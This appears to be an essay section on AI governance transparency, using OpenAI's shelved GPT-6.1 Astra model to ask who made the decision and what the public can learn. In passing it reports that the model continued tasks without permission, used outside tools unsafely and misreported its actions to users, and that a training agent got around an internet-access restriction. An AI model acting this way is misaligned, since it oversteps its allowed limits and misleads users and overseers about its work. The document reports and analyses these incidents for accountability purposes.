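OpenAI's decision to shelve a model shows how much outsiders can learn when these arrangements stop a release. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned an October launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

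OpenAI's safety team found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press why the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain on the trade-offs in any safety decision, including the one between persistence and obedience. The new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against the danger of a model that persists when it should stop and ask.

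Neither Mint's account nor Rai's identifies who made the decision. The chief executive may have accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group against the release. Jain's team may have persuaded the executives without a formal recommendation, or the board committee may have used its power to delay. An outsider would learn something different about the company from each possibility. If the committee had to step in, for example, the executives had presumably wanted to go ahead.

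Two months later, in its November post, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when "we need more time to meet our safety standards", but didn't identify who "we" were. Jain spoke for the decision in public, but that doesn't show that Jain made it or would have been accountable for the opposite decision.

The public learned what kind of behaviour worried the testers and that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, but not how much more. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and that the Wall Street Journal did not identify them. Without the names and scores, other companies can't check their own models for the same fault, and outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard.

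If OpenAI had released the model, it would have had to disclose more in California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report, neither of which is required for a shelved model. If OpenAI's staff had used the model for their own work, its catastrophic risks would have belonged in a quarterly summary that the public can't read. The public therefore learns least from these laws about the models that a company itself judged too unsafe to sell.

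A voluntary report on a shelved model would do little harm to its developer's sales, because the model isn't for sale, but lawyers could still use the report as evidence.

OpenAI can publish a finding quickly when it chooses to. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had reached its "critical" level for hacking, a conclusion it had come to the night before. An announcement made that quickly almost certainly left out some results, but outsiders learned the conclusion while it could still affect their plans.

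Mint reports that on September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The person on duty may have needed that time to understand the alert, or may have understood it at once and had to find someone with the authority to stop an expensive run. The published times fit both explanations, but only the second would show a fault in how the company assigns its duties.

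### Duties on paper and in practice

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, but outsiders can't tell from the approval whether either of them read past the first ten pages. The best evidence would be records like those the invented company keeps, though companies rarely publish them.

The public documents could also make a company look worse than it is. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office. Officials there may therefore know the names and duties marked "not stated" in the table, which a Californian official with only the public version would not know.

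Documents can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could meet every week and change nothing, or it could have stopped three models that nobody outside the company has heard of. OpenAI could distinguish these cases, without revealing anything about the models, by publishing a yearly count of the group's recommendations and how often management rejected them.

Outsiders occasionally learn more. In its interviews at Anthropic, METR could ask who had done what, and the lawsuit in California may reveal who read what at OpenAI. The AI Office can ask for records of key risk decisions without a lawsuit. It could start by asking who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and what they had read, although OpenAI might reply that the Code does not cover a model it never put on the market.
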